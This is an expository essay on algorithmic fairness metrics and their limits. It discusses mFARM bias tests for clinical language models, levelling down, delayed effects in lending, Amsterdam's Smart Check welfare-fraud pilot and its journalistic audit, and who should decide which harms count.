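Researchers can list the harms they want to detect and design a metric for each, instead of starting with an error rate. Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues (2025) did this in *mFARM* for language models that advise doctors. They used hospital records to create two tasks: deciding whether an emergency patient needs immediate care, and whether a patient in hospital should get opioid painkillers. As in a paired test, only the patient's stated race and gender changed, but each case had 13 versions, one that mentioned neither and 12 with different combinations of the two.

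Their five metrics cover three kinds of harm:

- *Allocational harm*: the model's predictions are consistently higher or lower for one group.
- *Stability harm*: the predictions vary more within one group, or move further from those for the version without race or gender.
- *Latent harm*: the predictions for one group are distributed differently, or the effect of the demographic description grows as the predicted probability rises.

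One of their examples shows why comparing averages isn't enough. A model gives four patients in group A probabilities of 0.72, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.69. It gives four patients in group B, with the same medical facts, 0.95, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.50. Both groups average 0.70, and a threshold of 0.70 would flag two patients in each. But the predictions for group B are far less consistent, so doctors have less reason to rely on them.

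The researchers combined the five metrics into a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is fairest. With detailed medical notes, four small open models scored between 0.47 and 0.92 on the two tasks. When the models received only the patient's age and main complaint, the scores fell to between 0 and 0.33. A hospital that tests a model on complete records could therefore miss unfairness that appears when a patient has just arrived and staff know little.

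Mistral-7B had the highest of those scores, 0.92, on the emergency task, where it was right only 51% of the time. Half of the patients needed immediate care, so guessing would have done about as well. A model that gives everyone the same answer treats all groups equally but is useless, so Adappanavar and colleagues also report a score that combines fairness with accuracy.

mFARM detects more kinds of difference than a single error rate does, but it doesn't measure how serious they are. Its metric for allocational harm counts how often one group's prediction is higher than another's, whether by 0.001 or by 0.3. None of the five metrics takes into account whether the difference led to a wrong decision or what that decision would cost the patient. Missing a heart attack is much worse than giving someone an unnecessary bed, and a hospital would have to add that judgement itself.

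### Equality by making things worse

Suppose a model detects 90% of cancers in one group of patients and 70% in another. A developer could close the gap by reducing the first group's rate to 70%, which is called levelling down. The model would then miss 20 more of every 100 cancers in the first group and find no more in the second. The gap in detection rates would be zero, just as if the developer had raised the second group's rate to 90%.

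This can happen without anyone intending it. As Mittelstadt and colleagues explain, fairness methods usually search for the most accurate model that satisfies a condition of equality. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some of these. The method therefore moves some patients with uncertain predictions in the worse-served group from low risk to high risk, which finds more cancers. It also moves some in the better-served group from high risk to low risk, which misses more cancers and helps no one.

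Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular software packages, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and in both the gap between groups narrowed partly because the better-off group's rate fell. They also cite a study of image recognition in which most fairness methods reduced the average detection rate for every group. Researchers often report only the size of the gap, so readers can't tell which group's rate changed. Publishing each group's rate before and after the fairness method is applied would let them see this.

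They propose a *minimum rate constraint*, which requires the model to reach a certain rate for every group. With a minimum of 85%, the first group could stay at 90%, while the model would have to find 15 more cancers per 100 in the second. Making the first group worse off would not help the developer meet the requirement.

Mittelstadt and colleagues compared two requirements on a standard dataset in which an ordinary model gave women favourable predictions much less often than men. Requiring equal selection rates raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. Requiring a suitable minimum selection rate instead raised the women's rate to the men's original level and left the men's unchanged.

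Minimum rates have drawbacks too. Meeting them requires changing predictions the model is more confident about, which usually sacrifices more accuracy for the same reduction in inequality. In cancer screening, that means more false alarms, and someone has to pay for the extra scans. Choosing the minimum is also a moral and financial decision.

### When does equality itself matter?

Egalitarians can reply that very few of them value equality alone. A *pluralist* egalitarian cares about both equality and people's welfare. On this view, cutting cancer detection to 70% improves equality but damages health so badly that the result is worse overall. Levelling down is therefore a strong objection to methods based only on the gap, but a weak objection to valuing equality.

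A minimum can also leave a troubling inequality in place. A model that detects 99% of cancers in white patients and 85% in Black patients meets a minimum of 85% for both groups. Black patients could still reasonably ask why the hospital accepts a worse service for them, especially if it could afford to improve it.

Equality matters most directly when one person's gain is another's loss. Suppose 100 men and 100 equally qualified women apply for ten jobs, and a model selects eight men and two women. Selecting 8% of each group would take 16 jobs. With only ten, the women's rate can rise to 5% only if the men's falls to 5%. Three women then get the jobs that three men lose, so this isn't levelling down. Cancer screening can raise the same problem if the hospital has a fixed number of scans.

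Levelling down can sometimes serve a good cause. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast two American cases. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black and white residents alike lost access to the pools, but the closure still expressed contempt for Black residents. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. This pressured the state to extend the right to marry, and gay and lesbian residents understood it as support. A developer could use the same tactic by refusing to release a model to anyone until it works well enough for everyone.

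### A fair system that nobody should build

Some systems would be wrong however fairly they treated different groups. *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), a satire by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin, describes a system that selects old people and grinds them into food. An audit finds that it selects white men more often than other groups, so the developers make it fairer by raising the other groups' selection rates, which kills more people. The corrected system still selects 44.6% of white men who aren't transgender, and it now selects between 41% and 57% of every other group.

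Selection rates and error rates describe how a system distributes something, and they would look similar whether that thing were a harm or a benefit such as free dental care. An auditor needs other grounds to decide whether anyone should distribute it.

*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026), a sequel about language models, mocks the idea that consulting more people is enough to solve this. Its fictional company trains a system on the values of 32 communities, so that it kills each group at the rate the community prefers, and gives victims ten seconds to appeal. The company asks people how the system should choose its victims but never whether it should exist, which is why it matters who is allowed to refuse a system.

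Real governments have also answered a charge of discrimination by extending a harsh measure to more people. In 2004, the House of Lords ruled against a British law that allowed the government to detain foreign, but not British, terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how the government responded by restricting the liberty of both groups. This addressed the complaint about unequal treatment, but not the objection to punishing people without a trial.

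### Effects that appear later

Most fairness metrics describe a single round of decisions, but a decision can change a person's prospects in the next round. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models this for loans. It assumes that repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying would then gain about 53 points on average, while one with a 60% chance would lose 15. Borrowers break even on average when their chance of repaying is about 67%.

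If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying. Left to itself, it would lend only to people above that threshold, whose scores are likely to rise.

Liu and colleagues then used about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003 to simulate what happens when the bank must lend to the same share of Black people as of white people. The bank could comply by lending to fewer white people or to more Black people. White people made up 82% of the model's population, so turning them away would have cost the bank more, and it mainly lent to more Black people instead. So many of these borrowers were likely to default that the average Black credit score fell, even though the requirement was meant to help Black people.

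Equal lending rates don't always lower the average Black score. When a default cost the bank ten times its profit on a repaid loan, the bank lent more cautiously to everyone, and equal rates no longer lowered that average. Requiring equal approval rates among people who would repay didn't lower it in either case. Liu and colleagues also found that equal lending is more likely to help if the bank has been underestimating a group's ability to repay. Their model assumes that being refused a loan does no harm, which is unrealistic for someone who needs a car to get to work.

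Fairer decisions can benefit both sides in the long run. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies a similar lending model and finds that giving fairness more weight can eventually help disadvantaged applicants at no cost to the lender. This can happen if borrowers near the lender's break-even point tend to improve their scores by repaying, which makes them better customers next time. The trade-off between fairness and profit in the lender's old data then disappears.

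Accuracy needs careful interpretation because it can rise as a result of harm to borrowers. When a lender's loans damage some borrowers' finances, those borrowers become easier to reject correctly, which can make the lender's model more accurate.

Equal rates can also hide a long-term problem if the same people benefit every time. In lending simulations, *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) found that a policy can treat groups almost equally while repeatedly lending to the same wealthy people within each group. Under one equal-opportunity policy, 15% to 26% of each group never received a loan. Some pymetrics applicants were similarly rejected by every employer. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) argues that chance and social networks can produce long-term unfairness even if every decision is fair and based on merit.

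One alternative is to invest in people instead of only adjusting who gets selected. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) found in a simplified model that simple investment policies can eliminate long-term gaps with little loss to the decision-maker. Whether this works in practice depends on knowing which investments help.

### Metrics as an alarm

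Defenders of fairness metrics can answer that the metrics are meant to show that something may be wrong, not to provide a complete theory of justice. Even critics accept much of this. Mittelstadt and colleagues call metrics used only for diagnosis "a helpful warning", and Gupta and colleagues say that standard metrics are incomplete rather than flawed.

Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, Selbst and colleagues explain, a low impact ratio was only the first step. The ratio alone could not show whether the employer's test was related to the job, or whether the employer had refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.

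Measuring gaps between groups is worthwhile because it can reveal bias, as it did when Obermeyer and colleagues studied the hospital model that predicted costs. But it can also miss harms. A welfare office with equal false positive rates across groups would get no warning that its mistakes were costing poor claimants their rent.

The defence is much weaker when a developer trains a model to close the gap. If a cancer model detects 90% of cases in one group and 70% in another, the cause may be a shortage of records from the second group. The gap is a reason to collect more records. If the developer instead changes doubtful predictions until the two rates match, the shortage remains, but people who compare the rates will no longer see a sign of it.

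## What happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair fraud model?

Amsterdam built a welfare model that wrongly flagged too many people from one group, and the city tried to fix this by adjusting the training records. The adjusted model did well on past applications, but when staff used it on new ones, the gap between groups reversed.

Outsiders can seldom follow such a case in detail. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there is little evidence on how public-sector systems behave once officials use them. But Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documents as soon as the newsroom asked in early 2023, partly because the city was proud of them. In the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reporters from Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw tell the story from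 both sides.

### How Smart Check worked

Normally a caseworker in Amsterdam reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. An investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people", said Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator.

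The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked the flag, a second investigated and a third decided on the application, according to *Researchworthiness*, a machine-translated entry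 in the government's Algorithm Register.

The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which caused two problems. More than half of the investigations were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. The label also depended on judgement, as the city admitted, so the model could learn the caseworkers' biases.

### The first model on four metrics

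Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Metric | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

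The model was 1.7 times as likely to flag an honest non-Dutch applicant as an honest Dutch one, but its false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, was higher for Dutch applicants. This is because the base rates differ. The four metrics together imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were worth investigating.

The nationality gap was larger when the city divided people by Western and non-Western nationality. Non-Western applicants were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

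### Why the city chose false positive share

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share across groups, meaning the share of a whole group that the model wrongly flags. Officials chose this measure because needless investigations harm people, and they argued that if such investigations are going to happen, every group should bear the same burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused on how efficient the predictions were.

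There was also a practical reason to use false positive share. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022), a guide for the city's developers, recommends it when information about the people a model did not flag is missing.

The handbook also contains a decision tree, developed at the University of Chicago, that helps developers choose a metric by answering a series of questions. One question is whether they trust the labels. If they don't, the tree directs them away from error rates and towards *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a decision stay the same if the person's protected attribute were different. Amsterdam had some reason to take that branch, because it had admitted its labels were subjective. But according to the handbook, people seldom agree on the causal model this requires.

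False positive share also has a weakness when base rates differ. Suppose the city had cut the non-Dutch figure to 13.7%, matching the Dutch one, while the base rates stayed at 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch applicants. The two groups would have carried equal burdens, but 34% of honest non-Dutch applicants would have been wrongly flagged, compared with 26% of honest Dutch applicants, because honest people made up 40% of the non-Dutch group and 53% of the Dutch group.

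### Reweighting the training records

To close the nationality gap, the team used *reweighting*, which makes some training records count for more than others. The table shows how this works, using invented numbers. Before reweighting, 40% of the Western records and 60% of the non-Western records are worth investigating.

| Type of record | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
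| Western, not worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

After reweighting, half of each group's weighted records are labelled worth investigating, so nationality no longer helps to predict the label. Features that merely stand in for nationality then become less useful for prediction. Amsterdam changed its weights in these directions but made no adjustment for any other group.

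The method worked on past applications, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, took these results as permission to continue "because it was fair".

Other gaps remained or grew. The model was still more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The gap in false discovery rates widened substantially, and so did the gap in wrong flags between full-time parents and other applicants.

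The city had also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the first model's pattern. The city wrote in the register that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost every sensitive characteristic. The entry still lists this as an advantage, though it marks the model as out of use.

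### The 2023 pilot

Between April and August 2023 (the sources disagree on the exact months), the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. This time a flag could have consequences for the applicant. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

| Who or what did the screening | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Gender wrongly flagged more often |
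|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women |

Lighthouse also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not checked. The city's handbook lists 20 protected attributes, including pregnancy and civil status but not parenthood. Officials had reason to suspect that parents might be treated differently, because Amsterdam had earlier used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted parenthood as a risk factor.

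Accounts of the model's effectiveness conflict. In its project summary, the City of Amsterdam reports that Smart Check appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. These accounts can't both be true of the same comparison, because if the city investigated more people and was right about as often, it also investigated more people needlessly. Lighthouse's account is more convincing because Lighthouse published the group totals behind it.

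### What could explain the reversal?

Lighthouse thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. Suppose that half of the training records but only 7% of new applications are worth investigating, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27. For new applications, those odds have to be multiplied by 0.07 / 0.93, which brings them down to about 0.10. An application that just reaches the threshold would then have only a 9% chance of being worth investigating.

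This would explain the extra investigations, and raising the threshold would have reduced them. It is less obvious why a low threshold would reverse a bias. It could do so if one group had many honest people with middling scores, since lowering the threshold flags those people first.

A group's false positive share is its selection rate multiplied by its false discovery rate. In the first test, a flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be right than a flag on a Dutch applicant, so non-Dutch applicants had the worse share only because the model flagged them more often. Reweighting reduced the difference in flags. If the model had flagged 45% of both groups and the false discovery rates had stayed the same, 17.8% of Dutch applicants and 15.0% of non-Dutch applicants would have been wrongly flagged. The correction could therefore have overshot without the model learning a new prejudice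 against Dutch people. The false discovery rates probably changed too, so this explanation is only a possibility.

The earlier test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022, during the pandemic. People applying in 2023 may have had different jobs, savings and housing, so the weights that balanced the groups in the older data may not have balanced them a year later.

Whether 1,600 applications are enough to distinguish the gap between women and men from chance depends on how common wrong flags were. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, a difference of 2.2 points. The margin of error is about 3 points, so chance could explain the difference. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the margin would be about 4 points and the difference would be 4.4, just large enough to be hard to dismiss as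 chance.

De Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing. At the pilot's pace, this would have added roughly 4,000 to 6,000 applications and cut the margin of error by about half. It would also have meant using a possibly discriminatory model on thousands of people who needed money, and some of the team were already uncomfortable with that.

More applications alone wouldn't have settled the matter, because the city relied on its own staff's judgments to record who deserved a flag. An unflagged applicant counted as correctly left alone if caseworkers agreed that there was no need to investigate, and nobody checked further. If staff were more lenient towards Dutch applicants, the model's flags on them would look wrong more often even when they were right. Lighthouse also reports that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the model with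 caseworkers on the same applications. To separate these explanations, the city would have needed both to screen the same applications, and it would have needed to investigate a random sample regardless of what either recommended.

### Limits of the audit

European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual applicants' records. So, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists wrote the tests, city officials ran them on the real data, and the journalists received only totals. Other cities could copy this arrangement, but journalists would have to trust officials not to alter the numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign that Amsterdam's officials had done so, and the totals largely matched internal reports.

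The results were harder to reproduce. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were the same.

The audit divided applicants in eight ways, three of them by age limit, and none combined two attributes. If the eight comparisons had been independent, testing each at the usual 5% significance level would have produced at least one false alarm about a third of the time.

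Lighthouse also overstated one conclusion. It compared fairness to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another". The incompatibility theorems don't go that far, and better data can shrink every gap at once. Suppose such data had halved the first model's wrong flags in both groups and left the right flags alone:

| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | With half the wrong flags |
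|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 16.5 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.7 points |

All four gaps narrow, and nobody is worse off. Reweighting gives a model no new information about anyone, so it mostly moves flags from one group to another, which makes a trade-off much more likely. Lighthouse's description fits what happened in Amsterdam, but it shouldn't discourage a city from looking for better data.

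### The Participation Council

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council was an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. City staff first presented Smart Check to it in late 2021.

"Everyone was against it," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime Council member who in the 1970s had helped found a group for women on welfare. After two more meetings, the Council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Two months later, the city's analysts ran the test that exposed the first model's bias.

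The Council objected to using birth year as a sign of risk, and to the lack of transparency and democratic control. It also considered the whole method disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the pilot's 1,600 applications would include about 48 fraudulent ones, and the city would score everyone's personal data to find them. Smart Check also looked for serious mistakes that weren't fraud, so the 3% is an inexact comparison. But the caseworkers' results suggest a similar rate, since they flagged about 7% of people and more than half of their investigations found nothing.

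The developers removed age and several other variables in response, and carried on. De Koning doubted that any version would have satisfied the Council, where he saw "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He may be right that it would never have agreed, but its argument about proportionality had little to do with emotion, and removing variables didn't address it.

Elected politicians had even less influence at this stage. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the project in March 2023, after years of development, and felt that officials were informing the council instead of asking it to decide.

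### An adviser's objections

Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, had been informally advising the city on its algorithms for almost two years. He told the reporters that he nearly fell out of his chair when he saw the plan for Smart Check in February 2023.

In a letter to officials, he argued that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, and that if the city fixed that, the model might still be unfair to those women in certain postal codes. His logic was right, and Kearns and colleagues described the same problem as fairness gerrymandering. Reweighting also widened the gap for parents, which shows that correcting one bias can make another worse. But the city never tested combinations of attributes, so nobody knows whether migrant women fared worse. The objection also applies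 to any other way of choosing whom to investigate, including caseworkers' judgement.

De Zwart's objection was more basic. He questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge future behaviour "that fundamentally you cannot predict". This doesn't quite fit Smart Check, which assessed applications that people had already submitted. A better version of the complaint is that applicants came under suspicion because other people with similar records had made mistakes. Amnesty International went further in June 2026, calling for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and urging agencies to stop using them at once (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*). Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that advises ministries, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

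In November 2023, de Zwart advised the city to end the project. He said it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and the city had not shown that the model was useful or necessary enough to justify that risk. The second point was by then the strongest argument against Smart Check, because it did not depend on how fairness was defined. If the model found errors no more reliably than caseworkers did, there was little benefit to weigh against the possible harm.

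He also suggested using the technology to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A wrong flag would then lead to an unnecessary offer of help, and missing someone would be the more serious mistake.

### Back to the caseworkers

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff who could talk to people in person.

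Some people who had worked on Smart Check were unhappy with the decision. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, pointed out that the city had returned to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. "It's a bit like no decision," he said. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold a model to a higher standard than the humans it would replace, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the humans.

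Van der Vliet replied that the Council had always said the old process discriminated. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the paperwork recipients must file whenever something changes, and officials' distrust of them.

Berkers is right that ending the pilot did nothing for the people whom caseworkers wrongly flag. But that alone doesn't justify keeping the model, which in Lighthouse's analysis led to more investigations and made mistakes in the same directions as the caseworkers. The better criticism is that Amsterdam found bias in its own staff and didn't correct it. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

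The problem extends beyond Amsterdam. In October 2026 the Dutch social affairs minister asked for an investigation of the national benefits agency UWV, after journalists revealed an internal analysis showing that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. According to *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the agency's board had held the analysis since December.

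Amsterdam could keep checking its caseworkers for bias without an algorithm. Its handbook suggests using the false discovery rate to compare a model's biases with those of human decision-makers, and the city could calculate this rate from the investigations its staff already carry out.

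## Who should decide which harms count?

In Amsterdam, officials chose needless investigations as the harm to equalise and chose to close the gap between nationalities. The welfare recipients on the Participation Council could object but not decide. Other organisations leave these choices to a vendor, a lawyer or whichever data scientist writes the test. There are serious arguments for having different people make them.

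### Legislators and their experts

Rules against discrimination should apply equally to everyone, and an inspector should be able to test whether a company obeys them. If every employer agreed on its own fairness metric with its applicants, someone who applied to ten companies could face ten definitions of fairness, and each company could push for a definition it already met. A legislature can set one rule for all employers, and voters can replace the legislature.

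Legislators need experts because a rule can look sensible but be impossible to follow. A law that required equal false positive, false negative and false discovery rates would make almost every model illegal wherever base rates differ. Experts can also explain what a metric can't determine, as Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist in Eindhoven, did in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in her university's news site, Cursor, she concluded that fairness methods can measure how many more men than women a hiring model selects, but can't determine whether the difference is justified, whom to compare the applicants with, or what the rejected women lose.

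Weerts also distrusts the habit of making a model as accurate as possible and then requiring it to select equal numbers of men and women. She says there are "a billion ways to achieve that", and many have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality. For example, an employer could meet the requirement by choosing men carefully and women at random.

The Institute advises organisations to assess their algorithms with a team that includes at least a legal expert, someone who knows the field and a data scientist. That minimum doesn't include anyone the system will judge, which is the main weakness of leaving the choice to experts. Calling a decision technical can also remove it from political debate. *Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022), a survey of 58 critiques of fairness research, retells an example from American insurance. When civil rights and feminist activists challenged insurers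 for setting prices by risk class, the industry presented fairness as a complex, apolitical matter for specialists. The argument then shifted from whether insurers should classify people this way to whether their predictions were accurate.

Legal definitions also change, sometimes abruptly, as US federal policy on disparate impact did under Executive Order 14281. Selbst and colleagues argue that people in a democracy should be able to contest what counts as discrimination, so writing one definition into code means taking a side in a continuing argument.

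There is still a convincing case for a legal minimum. The law could forbid some uses outright and make every company publish the counts from which anyone can compute a fairness metric, leaving the rest open to argument. But somebody would have to notice the harms that the law doesn't mention.

### The people affected

People who live with a system's decisions often know things that its designers don't. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that proposed new school start times in Boston. Its designers wanted to cut busing costs, improve racial equity and suit the sleep patterns of students of different ages. They overlooked families with children at several schools, and poorer parents in particular often couldn't change their working hours. The proposal failed for lack of support. A few conversations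 with parents might have revealed the problem before anyone built the tool.

Researchers have also asked people without technical training to audit models. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) had 30 people assess a model that rated loan applicants as good or bad risks, in individual sessions of nearly two hours each. Participants picked the features on which the model shouldn't discriminate, chose or invented a metric for each, and set the largest gap they would accept.

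The analysis covers 26 participants, who picked six features on average. The most common choices were gender and being a foreign worker, with 21 people each, and age, with 20. Fifteen people also picked whether the applicant had a registered telephone, which one of them called "just nonsense" as a basis for credit. Most participants used different metrics for different features.

They generally preferred to compare individuals or narrow groups. They most often chose counterfactual fairness (the same decision whatever the applicant's age, for example). Others wanted to compare people with many dependents to people with few only if their salaries or savings were similar. When they invented a metric, they usually combined two existing ones, for example by requiring both counterfactual fairness and equal approval rates among people who would repay. Nobody chose equal selection rates, the idea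 behind the four-fifths rule.

Cheng and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 people about a tool that helps hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. For each of five attributes, including the family's race and the child's age, the researchers asked whether a fair tool should ignore the attribute, flag equal shares of each group, or make errors equally often for each group. Participants could say yes to more than one option.

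| | Luo and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Rating loan applicants | Screening reports of child abuse |
| People | 26 potential borrowers | 8 social-work students, 4 parents |
| Options | Eight metrics, or invent one | Yes or no to three rules |
| Support for equal selection rates | 0 of 128 choices | 43% of answers |
| Most popular option | Counterfactual fairness (31 of 128 choices) | Equal error rates (67% of answers) |

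Someone can approve of equal selection rates when asked about them alone and still prefer another metric from a longer list, so the two studies don't show that borrowers reject equal rates while social workers like them. Several of Cheng and colleagues' participants called equal rates a good goal but didn't think that missing it made a tool unfair.

Neither sample represents the people most at risk. In Luo and colleagues' study, 29 of the 30 recruits had a university degree and 16 had never applied for a loan. The researchers deliberately didn't tell participants how the model would rate them, which limited self-interest but also meant nobody was judging their own refusal. Cheng and colleagues recruited parents through parent groups and their own social media, without specifically seeking families that an agency had investigated.

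The usual objection to letting lay people decide is that they don't understand the metrics well enough. Nine of Luo and colleagues' 26 participants said understanding the metrics took considerable time and effort, and ten changed their priorities during the session. Some of their demands would also be hard to check. Those who wanted equal error rates for foreign workers would accept a gap of only 3.2% on average. If the error rate is about 20%, an auditor needs roughly 1,200 people from each group, all with the same true outcome, to measure a gap that small.

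These are good reasons not to ask people to choose among formulas, but they don't justify excluding them from the decision. Affected people can say which mistakes matter and how much each would harm them, and analysts can look for a metric that tracks those harms. A claimant doesn't need to know the formula for a false positive rate to explain that a delayed payment would make her miss her rent.

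### Who set the goal?

Asking people to choose a metric assumes that the system should exist and that its target is acceptable. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want auditors to question both. Their power test has four questions:

1. **Who defined the problem?** The audit should name who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without the system.
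2. **Who controls the system?** It should disclose who owns the data and the model, and whether a public body could switch providers or shut the system down without losing essential data.
3. **Who receives the benefits and bears the errors?** It should count costs that the system shifts to other people, such as the time a claimant spends on documents and appeals.
4. **Who can contest the decision?** It should check that people can correct their data, reach a responsible official and get a timely remedy.

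The pymetrics models show why the first and third questions matter. An audit of their selection rates does not test the assumption that a good applicant plays the games like the client's current staff. It also leaves out the benefit to employers, which no longer had to read thousands of applications.

Ragnedda and Ruiu call it "bias laundering" when an institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn that choice into a technical target, and the public receives the result with an auditor's approval. Their main example is the hospital model that predicted cost instead of need. They quote the large simulated effect of correcting the model, not the smaller effect of retraining it on a better target, but the example still supports their argument.

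Philosophers make a related argument about *structural injustice*, an idea they take largely from Iris Marion Young. The term refers to disadvantages that arise when many people and institutions follow ordinary rules, so that no single wrongdoer is responsible. Suppose a woman moves three times in two years because her rent keeps rising. A lender treats frequent moves as a sign of risk and refuses her a car loan, and without a car she can't reach the better-paid jobs outside town. Her landlords, the lender and the employers may all have acted lawfully. Even if the lender's error rates were equal for men and women, she still couldn't reach those jobs.

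The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh concluded in 2022 that the current scope of research on algorithmic fairness doesn't accommodate injustices of this kind. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) replies that the purpose of fairness metrics is to capture structural injustice, even if researchers haven't made this clear. But this argument covers only what someone can evaluate from a decision system's own data, and the lender has no data on rents or distant jobs. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2025) propose measuring such conditions directly. Social determinants are features of people's surroundings that shape their lives, such as the number of clinics in a district.

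*Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (2022) treats bias in medical AI as occurring when a system interacts with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities. If so, a developer who corrects the model has dealt with only one of the causes, and other people may also have to act.

New technology can also change who has power inside an institution. Selbst and colleagues cite a study of two otherwise identical hospitals that bought CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians were already competing for authority, and once the scanners arrived, they also competed over who could run the machines and interpret the results. A risk score could have a similar effect on judges and probation officers.

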